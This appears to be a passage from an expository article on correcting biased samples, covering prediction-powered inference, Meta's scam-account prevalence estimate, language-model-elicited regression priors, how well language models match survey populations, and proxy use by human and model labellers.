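The gain disappears if the classifier makes too many mistakes. Suppose it flags 62 of 1,000 random streets as flooded, but only 20 of those are flooded and none of the others are. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.44 from counting the 20 floods directly. Darmon and colleagues also prove that the correction makes an estimate less accurate when the cheap labels were already adequate.

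A more serious limitation is that the checked cases must represent the target population. Meta wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but these came from a review queue that mostly contained accounts someone or something had already flagged. The experts classed 31.9% of them as scams. After weighting to match all accounts, the figure was 3.0%. (Meta altered the figures slightly for confidentiality.)

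When Darmon and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to one set of cheap labels without first correcting the sample, their estimate fell from 13.9% to 10.7%, still more than three times the weighted figure. The weighted figure may also be wrong, because the weights were so uneven that they considered the sample unreliable for the whole platform. They suggest, among other remedies, labeling more of the missing kinds of account.

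### Asking a language model

A language model is a much cheaper source of outside knowledge than new labels. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the coefficients from 300 of their biased samples and asked which features looked most suspicious. Recall@5, the share of the five most distorted coefficients that were among the model's top five picks, averaged 37.4%, compared with 16.8% for random guessing.

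The model did best when the researchers amplified a coefficient (42.7%) and worse when they reversed one (36.7%), though a wrong sign might seem easier to notice. One possible reason is that changing one coefficient also changed many others, so the five most distorted could include some that the researchers had not targeted. The researchers did not test whether acting on the model's answers would improve predictions.

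Language models also learned from the web, so they may share its selection bias. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proves that a language model's estimates can, under certain conditions, match the accuracy of estimates from human subjects. But the proof assumes that the training data are independent, representative draws from the population. Web text does not meet that assumption, so whether a model's knowledge matches a population has to be tested case by case.

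Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested this for regression coefficients. They asked language models to guess each coefficient and pulled the fitted coefficients towards those guesses. Standard data sets are a poor test because, as they point out, hundreds of tutorials give the signs of the coefficients. They therefore also tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on New York house sales from May and June 2026, after its training data ended. When the regression was fitted to 20 sales, the model's guesses reduced prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method. The advantage was gone by 100 sales. The model could not have memorised these sales, though it could have remembered older patterns in house prices.

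They then used the same model on 18 problems chosen by a rule fixed in advance, again with 20 training examples each.

| Number of problems | Prediction error compared with the best standard method |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7% to 7.4% lower |
| 8 | Between 1.2% lower and 3.7% higher |
| 4 | 8.8% to 57% higher |

Two of the four failures occurred on artificial data sets whose descriptions did not match how their creators had generated them. A language model can hardly know anything useful about such data sets. The other two failures occurred on real data.

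Asking several models is a weak safeguard. In Zou and Liu's main tests, errors had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between models from Anthropic and Google, and averaging 20 answers from one model was no more accurate than using one. Much of the error arose because the models answered a slightly different question. For example, a house with more bathrooms costs more partly because it is larger, but the regression needed the effect of bathrooms among houses of the same size. The correlations therefore do not show that the models share a bias from the web.

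Langseth and colleagues tested models' guesses on real differences between populations, such as those between heart patients in Cleveland and heart patients in Hungary and Switzerland. The guesses improved predictions for the new population on four of five data sets, by up to 7.9%. On three of the five, they improved predictions for the original population just as much, so they probably stabilized small-sample estimates instead of correcting for the change in population. The prompts also included the expected signs of the main coefficients, so some of the outside knowledge came from the researchers.

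Both studies use the training data to decide how far to trust the language model, which is risky when those data are biased. One rule that Zou and Liu tested rejects the model's guesses if they are farther from the estimates in the data than those estimates are from zero. In the house example, the selected sales give a difference of -£100,000. The rule therefore rejects a correct guess of +£100,000, which is £200,000 away, but accepts a wrong guess of -£50,000, which is only £50,000 away. Zou and Liu acknowledge that their checks will accept a guess with the same bias as the data. Cross-validation, which Langseth and colleagues use, would also reject the correct guess here. A surprising answer from a language model may therefore be most useful as a reason to look up 50 random sales.

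### Do language models know what populations are like?

*Population Fidelity* (2026) compares models' answers with survey results for different demographic groups. The models captured some of the differences between groups in 134 of the 164 combinations tested, but in only 7 were they more accurate than a baseline that gave every group the overall average answer.

*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) had models generate health-survey data for Colorado and Mississippi. The generated data were closer to the real data for Colorado, where people are richer and more educated. In both states, the models generated too few people without health insurance. One would expect these results if the web contains more text by and about better-off people, but comparing two states cannot establish the cause.

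*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models' answers to questions about values from the European Social Survey with those of 50,116 respondents. The models' answers were closer to those of richer people, more educated people and people in more Western countries. But the models were asked for their own answers, not for estimates of what people think, and training on human feedback may have influenced those answers as much as web text did.

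The way a designer questions a model also affects the accuracy of its answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models do worse when they imitate individual respondents than when they state the percentages directly. Stating percentages reduces the errors but does not eliminate them, so a designer would still need human data to check the results.

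### Who labels the reference sample

Even when a reference sample is perfectly random, the people who label it may rely on a proxy too. Suppose a designer draws 100 distant photographs with snow from the target population and pays crowd workers to label them. The workers cannot make out the animals, so they guess based on the popular pictures of wolves they have seen. They label 80 of the photographs "wolf", when only 50 show wolves. The reference sample then appears to confirm the model's 0.8. Hiring more workers would not help if they all guess the same way, and their agreement could look like a sign of quality.

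Cheaper labellers can also miss important cases. In Meta's scam study, expanded human review found only 17.3% of the scams experts had identified, after weighting, and two language-model classifiers each found about 30%. These figures depend on the same unreliable weights, but the cheaper labellers had seemed to do much better on the flagged accounts.

Language models may also use proxies that they did not learn from the sample they are given. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, had four models choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. Some of the numbers describing each patient differed between two hidden groups but had no bearing on how ill the patient was. The models also saw 80 other patients with their correct risk scores. Replacing a patient's irrelevant numbers with those typical of the other group changed the models' chance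 of choosing that patient by 21 to 29 percentage points. For a regression fitted to the same 80 examples, the average change was zero.

When Wu and Xiao made the same numbers informative, the regression's reliance on them rose to 23 points, while the models' reliance hardly changed. Part of the problem seems to be that models associate a higher number with greater need. In three of the four models, labels from "level 1" to "level 4" clearly had more influence than arbitrary codes with the same information. If a designer gives a language model a few correct examples and has it label the rest, the model's proxy could therefore end up in the reference labels.

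The safest labels come from something other than the picture, such as a tracking collar for wolves or a street water-level sensor for floods. These labels cost more each, but 100 random snowy photographs labelled using collar data would give an estimate of about 0.5 for P(wolf | snow), with a standard error of 0.05. Ten thousand labelled by the crowd workers would give an estimate of 0.8, with a standard error of only 0.004.
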